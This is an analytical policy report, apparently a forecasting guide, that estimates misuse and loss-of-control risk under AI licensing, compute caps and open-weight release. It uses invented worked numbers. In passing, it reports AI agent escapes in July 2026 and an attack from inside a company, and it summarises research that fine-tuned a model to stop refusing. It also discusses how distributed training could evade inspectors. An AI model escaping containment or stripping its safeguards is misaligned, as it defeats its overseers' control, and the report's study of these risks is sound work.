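An r of 0.30 implies a lot of displacement. Under licensing, regulated models refuse 25 more of every 100 attackers than before. Before the law, 7 of the 70 refused attackers found a substitute. If those 7 still do, r reaches 0.30 only when about 21 or 22 of the 25 newly refused attackers also find one. That could happen if an equally capable model were free to download, but seems less likely if the best substitute were much weaker. At an r of about 0.34, all 25 find a substitute and licensing has no effect on the rate.

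Incomplete compliance raises the rate too. Suppose a fifth of attackers use models whose developers ignore the law, and those models still help 30% of that group. Then q is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10, and with r at 0.10 the rate is 0.0176. This assumes that attackers don't choose a model because it is unlicensed. If they all switched to models from developers who ignore the law, q would return to 0.30 and the rate to 0.0248.

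### A licence before release or before training

For loss of control, the timing of the licence matters more. A licence required only before release does not cover models that a company uses internally, and the Hugging Face attack came from inside a company. Requiring the licence before training would cover those models, but the agency would have to decide before there is a model to test. It could look only at the developer's plans, safety record and perhaps earlier models, so it would probably miss more dangerous models.

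The worked case in the previous section had a rate of 0.001 catastrophes a year. Suppose that all of this risk comes from dangerous models, 30% of it from internal use, and that approved models take over the work of refused ones. Suppose also that the test of a finished model stops 80% of dangerous models, the review before training stops 50%, and each stops 10% of safe models.

| Licence required before | Dangerous models stopped | Share of the risk covered | Catastrophes a year |
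|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | None | None | 0.00100 |
| Release | 80% | 70% | 0.00046 |
| Internal use or release | 80% | 100% | 0.00023 |
| Training | 50% | 100% | 0.00057 |

With these figures, licensing before training is slightly worse than licensing before release, even though it covers more of the risk. It becomes better if internal use accounts for more than about 44% of the risk. That share may well grow as companies hand more of their own research to AI agents.

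The licence before internal use does best here because the agency can test a finished model before the company uses it. The draft SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would similarly have government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or external deployment. But the table omits a reason for acting before training. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) argues that officials can't easily verify that a company has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. A model that was refused a licence may therefore still exist, and someone could steal it or run it in secret.

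Testing itself carries some risk, as the two July 2026 incidents showed. A licensing agency would run many hacking tests on models it had not yet approved, so it would need to include the risk from those tests in its estimate.

### Laws close to licensing in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act gives officials strong powers to intervene, but developers don't need permission before release. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could also recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

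The EU has started to use its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked them for information. The AI Act exempts research activities, but the sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the Commission agrees, the Act will cover some of the internal use that a release licence does not.

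An Illinois law requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits. It takes effect at the start of 2027, with annual audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of state and federal rules. An auditor can find that a company is breaking its own safety rules, but the company does not need the auditor's approval to release a model.

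The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is weaker still. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and review by an independent board committee. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the companies only "believe" they "should" do these things, which commits them to nothing. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises.

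In practice, the US government's review of new models may be closer to licensing than any of these. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as de facto licensing. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner says it was unclear which models it covered. Without access to the rules, forecasters outside the process can hardly estimate the review's coverage or how often its tests are wrong.

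Besides the MONITOR Act's licensing regime, Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to halt a model, so a model officials were unsure about would stay on the market, the reverse of what usually happens under licensing. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects them to struggle to pass stronger rules, partly because President Trump dislikes anything that might hinder the industry.

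### Legal limits in the United States

A US licensing law would probably be challenged in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the likely challenges, starting with those based on the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens. In the 1990s, a developer named Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export encryption software, and a district court agreed that his software was a form of speech. Mark and Scher stress that the case is not a binding precedent.

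The First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if it did protect the model, courts would probably allow a licensing system that gives developers fair procedures for challenging a refusal. Administrative law seems to be a bigger obstacle. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make very important decisions, so a president probably could not create mandatory licensing from existing powers. Agencies also have to follow slow procedures when they write rules, and models may change faster than agencies can update them.

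A forecast that assumes only that Congress passes the law should include the risk that a court suspends it. If there is a 25% chance that a judge suspends the law for the whole period, the expected misuse rate is 0.75 × 0.0158 + 0.25 × 0.0248, or about 0.018 a year. A forecast that assumes the law takes effect shouldn't include this adjustment.

### What other licensing systems can tell us

Mark and Scher compare AI licensing with the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. US regulators certify an aircraft's design before a company can mass-produce it, monitor medicines after approving them, and require separate permission to build and to operate a reactor. Compliance rates from these industries may not apply to AI.

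This might be reasonable for large training runs. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, and that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Hiding an unlicensed training run of that size would be difficult for a company, as hiding a reactor would be. Smuggled chips are a weak point because they may not appear in official records.

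Displacement rates from aviation or nuclear power would be too low for AI users, because people can download AI models, unlike aircraft or reactors. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train. Encryption is a closer comparison, since people can copy software as easily as weights, but Bernstein's case concerned one author's rights and doesn't show how many others obeyed the export rules.

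Better evidence on compliance should arrive soon. Large developers must register with New York by January 1, 2027, so officials will be able to compare the list with the companies that qualify. Registering is much easier than delaying a product, however, so this comparison will probably overstate compliance with a licence. The six companies in the White House accord also agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If all six do, that will be encouraging but weak evidence, because even if they were a random sample of developers, the result would be compatible with a non-compliance rate as high as 39%.

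Researchers could measure displacement by tracking where users go when a model suddenly becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 did in June 2026. Most of those users would be harmless, and a determined attacker might search harder for a replacement, so the result would be a starting point for estimating r.

### Large firms and hidden development

Critics argue that licensing protects large companies from competition. A big developer can afford lawyers and months of testing, while a small one may run out of money waiting for approval. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". The unpublished US review could give large companies this kind of protection. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*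 (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that have read the rules are large, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

Licensing could also make dangerous work harder to observe. A company that is refused a licence to sell a model might use it internally instead. In the example of a licence before release, doubling the risk from internal use would raise the rate from 0.00046 to 0.00076 and cancel more than half of the benefit. Developers could also move to a country without licensing, and in the racing model, a rule that binds only the leader can help a less careful rival win.

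Ball proposes instead that private bodies, authorised by the government, certify developers who volunteer. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This would give companies a reason to stay visible, but a developer with little fear of lawsuits could decline to join.

Supporters of regulation reply that a law can exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act's requirements depend on a developer's size, and one of its sponsors, Rep. Scott Franklin, says it targets only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An exemption answers the worry about start-ups well, but it makes displacement easier because attackers can turn to exempt developers. Ball expects the cost of a given AI capability to fall about tenfold within a year. If he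 is right, a model that costs $100 million to train today could cost $10 million next year, which many exempt developers could afford. A size exemption therefore works best when the goal is to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities while other defences improve.

Entrenchment might even reduce the risk of losing control, since in the racing model fewer competitors can mean less pressure to cut corners. Customers could still pay more, and a few companies would hold more power, but a forecast of misuse and loss of control doesn't measure either harm.

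## Estimating risk under a compute cap

A cap that freezes training computation slows AI progress without stopping it, because developers can still make their algorithms more efficient. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training computation by algorithmic efficiency. For example, doubling the computation and tripling the efficiency gives six times the effective compute.

### How much time a cap buys

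Suppose a dangerous capability will appear once effective compute reaches 100 times today's highest level. (The hundredfold figure is invented, since nobody knows how much such a capability needs.) If training computation grows c times a year and algorithms become a times as efficient each year, the number of years this takes is

without a cap: ln 100 / (ln c + ln a)

with computation frozen: ln 100 / ln a

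With c = 5 and a = 3, the capability arrives after 1.7 years without a cap and 4.2 years with one, a delay of 2.5 years. Raising a to 6 shortens these times to 1.35 and 2.6 years, and the delay to about 1.2 years.

The estimate of c is fairly firm. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, and Bengio and colleagues both estimate that computation for leading models grows about fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates about fourfold a year over the past decade.

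Estimates of *a* vary far more. Bengio and colleagues give two to six times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several lower estimates, including 3.2 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts results from 38 tests on a single capability scale. It measures how much extra computation improves models built in the same way, then attributes the remaining progress to better algorithms. Its central estimate is six times a year, but this rests on three Llama families of four models each, and estimates across the families range from 1 to 50.

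At the top end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a 16- to 60-fold gain per year. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the pro-halt institute where Barnett and Scher work. This estimate measures how quickly developers reduce the computation needed to match an existing capability. That may be easier than reaching a new one, partly because developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers. Under a worldwide cap, developers would have no larger new models to copy, so 60-fold is probably too high for this purpose.

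The table keeps c at 5 and shows how much the choice of a matters.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years without a cap | Years with computation frozen | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.0 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 times | 1.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 times | 1.35 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 times | 1.05 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 60 times | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

These delays also assume that the cap applies at today's level. If the cap lets training runs grow tenfold first, algorithmic progress has to supply only the other factor of ten, which takes 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year. The delay then shrinks from 2.5 years to about five months.

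### Whether a cap slows algorithmic research

Researchers need computation to test new algorithms, so a cap could also reduce *a*. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations behind two families of open models, Llama and DeepSeek. About half would have been possible if each project had been limited to the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. A limit of eight H100s, a common AI chip, would also have allowed about half. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they performed the same calculations more efficiently.

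Published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale, so the innovations took more computation than the papers report. But researchers with less computation would use it more carefully. The count also weights minor and major improvements equally. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though this could change, because the computation used to develop new innovations has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. A cap on individual training runs would restrict research even less than the limits in this study, which apply to a researcher's total computation or hardware.

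*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect a larger slowdown, because it finds that some algorithms save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000 times, or about 2.7 times a year. For tiny runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the same period could be only 20 times, or about 1.35 times a year. No serious proposal sets a cap that low, but a freeze at any level would forgo the gains that appear only in larger runs. The same study finds that most of the progress came from a few big design changes, so one discovery could suddenly end a long delay.

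If a cap reduced a from 3 to 1.7, the hundredfold rise would take more than eight years instead of 4.2. If AI systems took over much of the research and raised a to 9, the rise would take 2.1 years. A cap on training does not prevent this acceleration, since developers could use existing models for the research.

### From delay to risk

Suppose that once the capability exists, catastrophe occurs at a rate of 2% per year (another invented figure). Without a cap, the capability exists for 8.3 of the next ten years, so the ten-year risk is 1 − exp(−0.02 × 8.3), or 15.3%. With the cap's 2.5-year delay, it exists for 5.8 years and the risk is 11.0%.

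This assumes that the delay changes only the date. The next table also includes a case where researchers use the added time to halve the annual rate, and one where a sudden catch-up after the cap doubles it.

| | Annual rate once the capability exists | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2% | 15.3% |
| Cap, with no other change | 2% | 11.0% |
| Cap, and the added time makes AI safer | 1% | 5.6% |
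| Cap, followed by a sudden catch-up | 4% | 20.7% |

The same cap can therefore cut the risk by nearly two thirds or raise it by a third. A 43% increase in the annual rate afterwards, to about 2.9%, would cancel the benefit of the delay.

A ten-year period also overstates the cap's benefit, because the cap only delays some of the risk past the end of the decade. Over 50 years, with the annual rate at 2% throughout, the risk is 62% without the cap and 60% with it. A short delay has a lasting benefit only if people use the extra time to reduce the danger.

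*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of an AI company to separate the risk of running an AI model for another month from the risk of moving up to a stronger one. In this analysis, slowing down doesn't by itself make any step up safer, and it adds months in which existing models could do harm. Delay helps only by giving safety research time to make later models less dangerous.

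In Gan's numerical scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A company can lower this to 8% by first putting all its computing power into safety research and then following the usual development path later, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. This is possible partly because the company's stock of chips keeps growing. If computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can do the planned research with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use some of the rest for safety. But the 75% is a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

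A training cap doesn't make companies spend their spare chips on safety. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules that would, such as requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computation to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. A forecaster who assumes the 5.6% outcome should be able to name the rule or incentive that would produce it.

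Growing stocks of chips can also make the end of a cap dangerous. Suppose a cap lasts two years while data centre capacity keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute under the cap reaches 9 times today's level. When the cap ends, developers have enough chips for training runs 25 times larger, so effective compute can jump from 9 to 225 times today's level. The dangerous capability would then arrive only a few months later than without a cap, and developers would have skipped the intermediate models from which they might have learned how to control it. The AI Futures Project warns of this kind of rapid jump if an international agreement dissolves. The jump would be smaller if companies built fewer data centres during the cap, or if officials raised the limit gradually.

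### How a cap loses force

Better algorithms are the most predictable way for a dangerous capability to become achievable under a compute cap. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, officials have to cut the limit by two thirds every year to hold effective compute steady. After five years, the limit would be 1/243 of its original level. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a cap under an international agency that could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms.

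As training becomes more efficient, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that training that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, a job that needs 10,000 chips today will fit on 16 in about six years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, this will take less than four years.

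Developers can also use more computation to run a model instead of to train it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often do better when they run for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training a model with 10 to 100 times as much computation can cut the computation needed to run it by about a factor of ten. If this trade also works in reverse, a developer whose cap cuts its training computation by a factor of ten could compensate by using roughly three to ten times as much computation on each answer. Each use would then be more expensive, but a well-funded group might need the capability only a few times.

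Distributed training splits one large run among many small clusters of chips. The total computation may exceed the legal cap, but no single facility is big enough to attract inspectors' attention. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett discusses responses such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. But a skilled developer might disguise the traffic, and lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters would bring many more harmless users under inspection.

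If only the United States imposes a cap, foreign developers may not need to hide their work. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, because Chinese companies could no longer copy American models and algorithms. The ten-year risk is 14.4% if a foreign rival reaches the dangerous capability six months after an uncapped American company would have, and 13.6% if it takes a year longer than that company. Both figures are closer to the 15.3% risk without a cap than to the 11.0% risk with a worldwide one.

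The fastest route determines when the capability arrives. If it would take 4.2 years under the cap at home but 2.2 years abroad, it arrives after 2.2 years, and closing a slower route doesn't change that date.

### A draft international agreement

The most detailed of these cap proposals, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is designed to close all the routes together. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China with three levels of control.

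| Computation used for training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

Only monitored facilities could hold more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. To find existing chips, the coalition would use sales records, intelligence agencies, power consumption data and inspections. It would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or monitoring harder, and use interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations. People could keep using existing models.

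Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, at least 100 times the limit. If efficiency tripled every year, new models trained at the limit would take more than four years to match today's best models and more than eight to match models trained with 100 times as much compute. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, the second figure would be about five years. The research restrictions are meant to slow these efficiency gains, which a cap alone would not do.

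Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025, but warn that later advances could weaken it. They admit that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so they chose a cautious limit. They also accept that the agreement would give up useful AI, end the US lead, risk exposing sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. A forecaster would have to combine the risk under the agreement with the chance that governments keep to it. If the agreement collapsed after several years, the idle chips could make catch-up especially fast.

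Other proposals would set much looser caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four specify thresholds. Their limits on total training computation range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it would take more than six years to make up that difference, so a forecasting question about a cap has to state the limit.

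### A limit that changes as officials learn

Officials who set a fixed cap have to choose the number before they know how dangerous the technology is. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a limit that changes as officials learn more. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The technology is either good or bad for society. People learn which it is by scaling it up, which risks irreversible harm, and by waiting, which delays any benefits.

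The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, because it suffers less of the harm or keeps more of the gains. The regulator works out what level it would choose in each period if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and sets that level as the maximum. The company can choose any level up to the maximum but faces an unlimited penalty for exceeding it. As the regulator learns more, it decides how far to raise the maximum.

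Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, no tax or other rule guarantees society a better result than the cap in the worst case over what the company privately knows and how much it likes to gamble. An invented example shows why. Suppose an expansion is worth 10 to society if the technology is good and −10 if it is bad. Society should want it only if the chance that the technology is good is above 50%. A company that gets the full gain of 10 but loses only 2 will expand if the chance is above one in six. If even this company goes slower than the cap allows, it has probably seen bad news, and society benefits from its caution.

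When the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also provably the only rule that has that guarantee and that a regulator can carry out without committing to it in advance. That is useful for governments, which often change course.

The result supports revising a cap as evidence arrives, but it doesn't show that any particular cap would reduce risk. The model has one company and no foreign rival, and it assumes that the regulator can observe the level of the technology and enforce a limit on it. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't specify where the limit should be. In practice, computation would be a poor measure of the technology's level because algorithms also improve. If they improved threefold a year, officials would have to cut the permitted computation by a third every year to keep effective compute from growing faster than twofold.

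In the model, caution also has a downside, because stopping all scaling would end learning by doing. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looked premature, because scaling had taught people a lot without causing significant harm.

### Whether governments can afford to wait

Waiting to learn more makes sense only if governments can still act on what they learn. *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could take away this ability. Barnett divides them into failures to track and monitor chips, changes that make training limits less effective, the creation or release of dangerous models, and political obstacles.

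He rates five as almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new methods that need less training, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can survive and spread on its own. Six others, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI, would be difficult to reverse. The remaining four, such as states refusing inspections, are reversible. Many of the fifteen make others worse. For example, if a country has many hidden chips, advances in distributed training become more dangerous.

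Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips now, keep chip manufacturing concentrated and develop ways to monitor how data centres use their hardware, none of which requires a cap today. His argument is persuasive even if one doubts that a cap will be necessary, provided these steps cost as little as he believes. But he gives no probabilities and says there are no clear signs of when it will be too late. If governments had a 10% chance each year of permanently losing the ability to impose a cap (an invented figure), there would be only a 59% chance that they could still impose one in five years.

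### Different effects on misuse and loss of control

A compute cap should reduce the risk of loss of control more than the risk of misuse. Loss of control depends heavily on what the most capable systems can do, while misuse also depends on how many people can get a capability that already exists. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that frontier progress has come mainly from more computation, and that better algorithms matter most for weaker models. Better algorithms can also help malicious users by reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities. A cap restrains progress from more computation much more than progress from better algorithms.

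In the starting case of the misuse formula, AI help gives an attacker a 0.25% chance of success, and the rate is 0.0248 successful attacks a year. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, better models would double that chance to 0.5% and raise the rate to 0.0433. A cap that prevents the improvement would keep the rate at 0.0248. But if cheaper training lets 30% of refused attackers find a substitute instead of 10%, the rate under the cap still rises to 0.0304. Officials might also have more companies to watch, since participants in the 2023 workshop expected compute limits to increase the number of leading developers.

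For loss of control, suppose more capable agents would double both the chance that operators fail to contain them and the chance that an uncontained action becomes a catastrophe. The rate in the worked case would then rise from 0.001 to 0.004 a year, and a cap could prevent the whole increase. But if companies used their spare chips to run twice as many agents, the rate under the cap would be 0.002 a year.

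Barnett and Scher rate both risks low under an international halt, but their halt includes controls on chips and deployment as well as on training. Under a cap alone, the risks depend largely on how governments and developers use the delay. Governments can introduce measures against misuse that they already understand, such as DNA screening. Preventing loss of control may require solutions that researchers haven't found yet, and nobody knows whether two and a half years would be enough to find them.

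## Estimating risk under open release

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't refuse their requests, ban them or switch the model off. Forecasting the risk of open release requires estimating how much harm results from this, and how much of that harm would have happened anyway because someone else would have published a similar model.

### What publication changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. More people can get open models, and users can adapt them freely and run them on their own hardware. Developers cannot withdraw the models after release and usually cannot see how people use them. Developers can attach conditions to the download, but malicious users can ignore those conditions.

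Safeguards trained into the model offer little protection either. In AISI's tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the safeguards of two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, barely hindered hacking tasks.

In the misuse formula, publication raises a, the share of attackers who get useful help. Suppose it rises from 0.37 to 0.9, because a tenth of attackers can't run the model or never look for it. (This figure and those in the other worked examples below are invented.) The rate becomes

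20 × (0.0005 + 0.9 × 0.002) = 0.046

or about one successful attack every 22 years instead of every 40. This assumes that the published model helps attackers as much as the best closed one. If the newly helped attackers gain only half as much, the rate is about 0.035.

The remaining tenth may not stay out of reach for long. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the leading models within a year.

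Mistakes also last longer when a model's weights are public. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it adds 0.04 successful attacks a year, and officials discover the danger after three months. If the developer can then withdraw the model, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.001 attacks. If the weights are public and defences take five years to catch up, it is 0.1 × 0.04 × 5 = 0.02 attacks, or twenty times as much. If a regulator wrongly delays publication, some benefits are lost, but the regulator can still allow it later.

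### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a decision adds beyond what would have happened without it. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating it and apply them to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
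| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already use automated tools | Photo editing and face-swapping tools already make such images |
| Existing defences | Defenders use similar tools to find and fix flaws first | Online platforms take images down |
| Evidence of added risk | No known successful cases by early 2024 | Non-experts have made vast numbers of images with open models |
| Ease of defending against it | AI also helps defenders | Hard, because the models run on ordinary phones and laptops |
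| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already published will still be misused |

They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for fake images. Newer evidence weakens the first judgement. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Researchers rather than criminals produced these attacks, but the result shows a capability for which there was little evidence in 2024.

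Six of the seven earlier misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined left some of the steps incomplete. Omitting a baseline can change a study's conclusion. Peppin and colleagues describe an experiment in which students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet. A later study of 45 people by the research organisation RAND included such a group and found no significant difference between the groups. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

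In the worked case, open release adds 0.046 − 0.0248 = 0.0212 expected attacks a year. Suppose a developer could publish now, and someone else will publish an equally capable model in four months either way. Publishing now only makes the extra risk start four months earlier, so it adds 0.0212 × 4/12, or about 0.007 expected attacks in total. If nobody else would publish such a model for three years, publishing now would add about 0.064.

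### When every developer makes the same argument

Suppose three developers have equally capable models and each expects the other two to publish today. Each correctly calculates that its own release adds nothing. All three publish, and the rate rises from 0.0248 to 0.046. If none had published, the rate would have stayed at 0.0248.

Each developer took the others' decisions as given, but a regulator can't do that, because its rule applies to all three. The marginal risk of a rule allowing open release is the full 0.0212 attacks a year, or about 0.11 over five years. The four-month calculation is right for the regulator only if a developer outside its jurisdiction would publish an equal model in four months.

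The reasoning can also fail when developers publish one after another. If each release raises the rate by 5% compared with the models already available, fifteen releases will roughly double it, although none looks alarming by itself. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already released, and finds that developers don't consistently state which one they use. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, adds that a developer can make any increase look acceptable by dividing it into smaller steps.

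*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares marginal risk with a principle in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. The principle works well for trains because each improvement raises the standard for the next train, whereas each riskier AI release can lower the standard for the next one.

Developers may also misjudge the baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that a company can't easily tell how capable or well safeguarded a rival's model is, so the company may weaken its own safeguards, wrongly believing that this adds no risk.

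### How far open models trail closed ones

The past lag between closed and open models helps estimate how soon someone else will publish an equal model. Epoch AI measured this lag with an index that combines many capability tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

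Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests that developers haven't seen and because closed companies sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong post, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its own comparison may overstate the gap if the outside companies hosting the open models for private tests ran them badly.

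AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

It isn't clear that the gap is still closing. In October, Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its index of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

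Suppose a rule stops closed models from helping attackers but lets other developers publish what they like. For any particular capability, the rule works only until an open model has it, so its benefit depends on the lag between closed and open models. If the rule holds the annual attack rate at 0.0248 instead of 0.046 during that lag, it prevents about 0.007 attacks with a four-month lag and 0.012 with a seven-month one.

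The rule remains useful after seven months because new capabilities keep arriving. If the harm that AI adds would otherwise double every year, keeping attackers four months behind lowers that harm by about 21% at any given time, and keeping them seven months behind lowers it by about 33%. Defenders can also use the delay to fix their systems if they have access to the closed models and act quickly.

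The US government's voluntary review is a restriction of this kind. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the review covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones.

Extending the rule to American open models might not help much, because the strongest open models come from China. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 151.6. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Chinese open models as pushing advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one government. A forecaster assessing a US ban on open release therefore has to estimate how much it would change which models attackers use.

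### OpenAI's worst-case study

Testing a model as released can't show how dangerous it might become after someone alters it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate that danger before OpenAI published gpt-oss. They made private versions of the larger model that no longer refused requests, then trained some further to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

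In biology, the altered model was generally a little better than the best existing open models but worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model at that level in biology could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model was strong on written questions but worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

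The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them, which would be a serious obstacle for an attacker trying to stay hidden.

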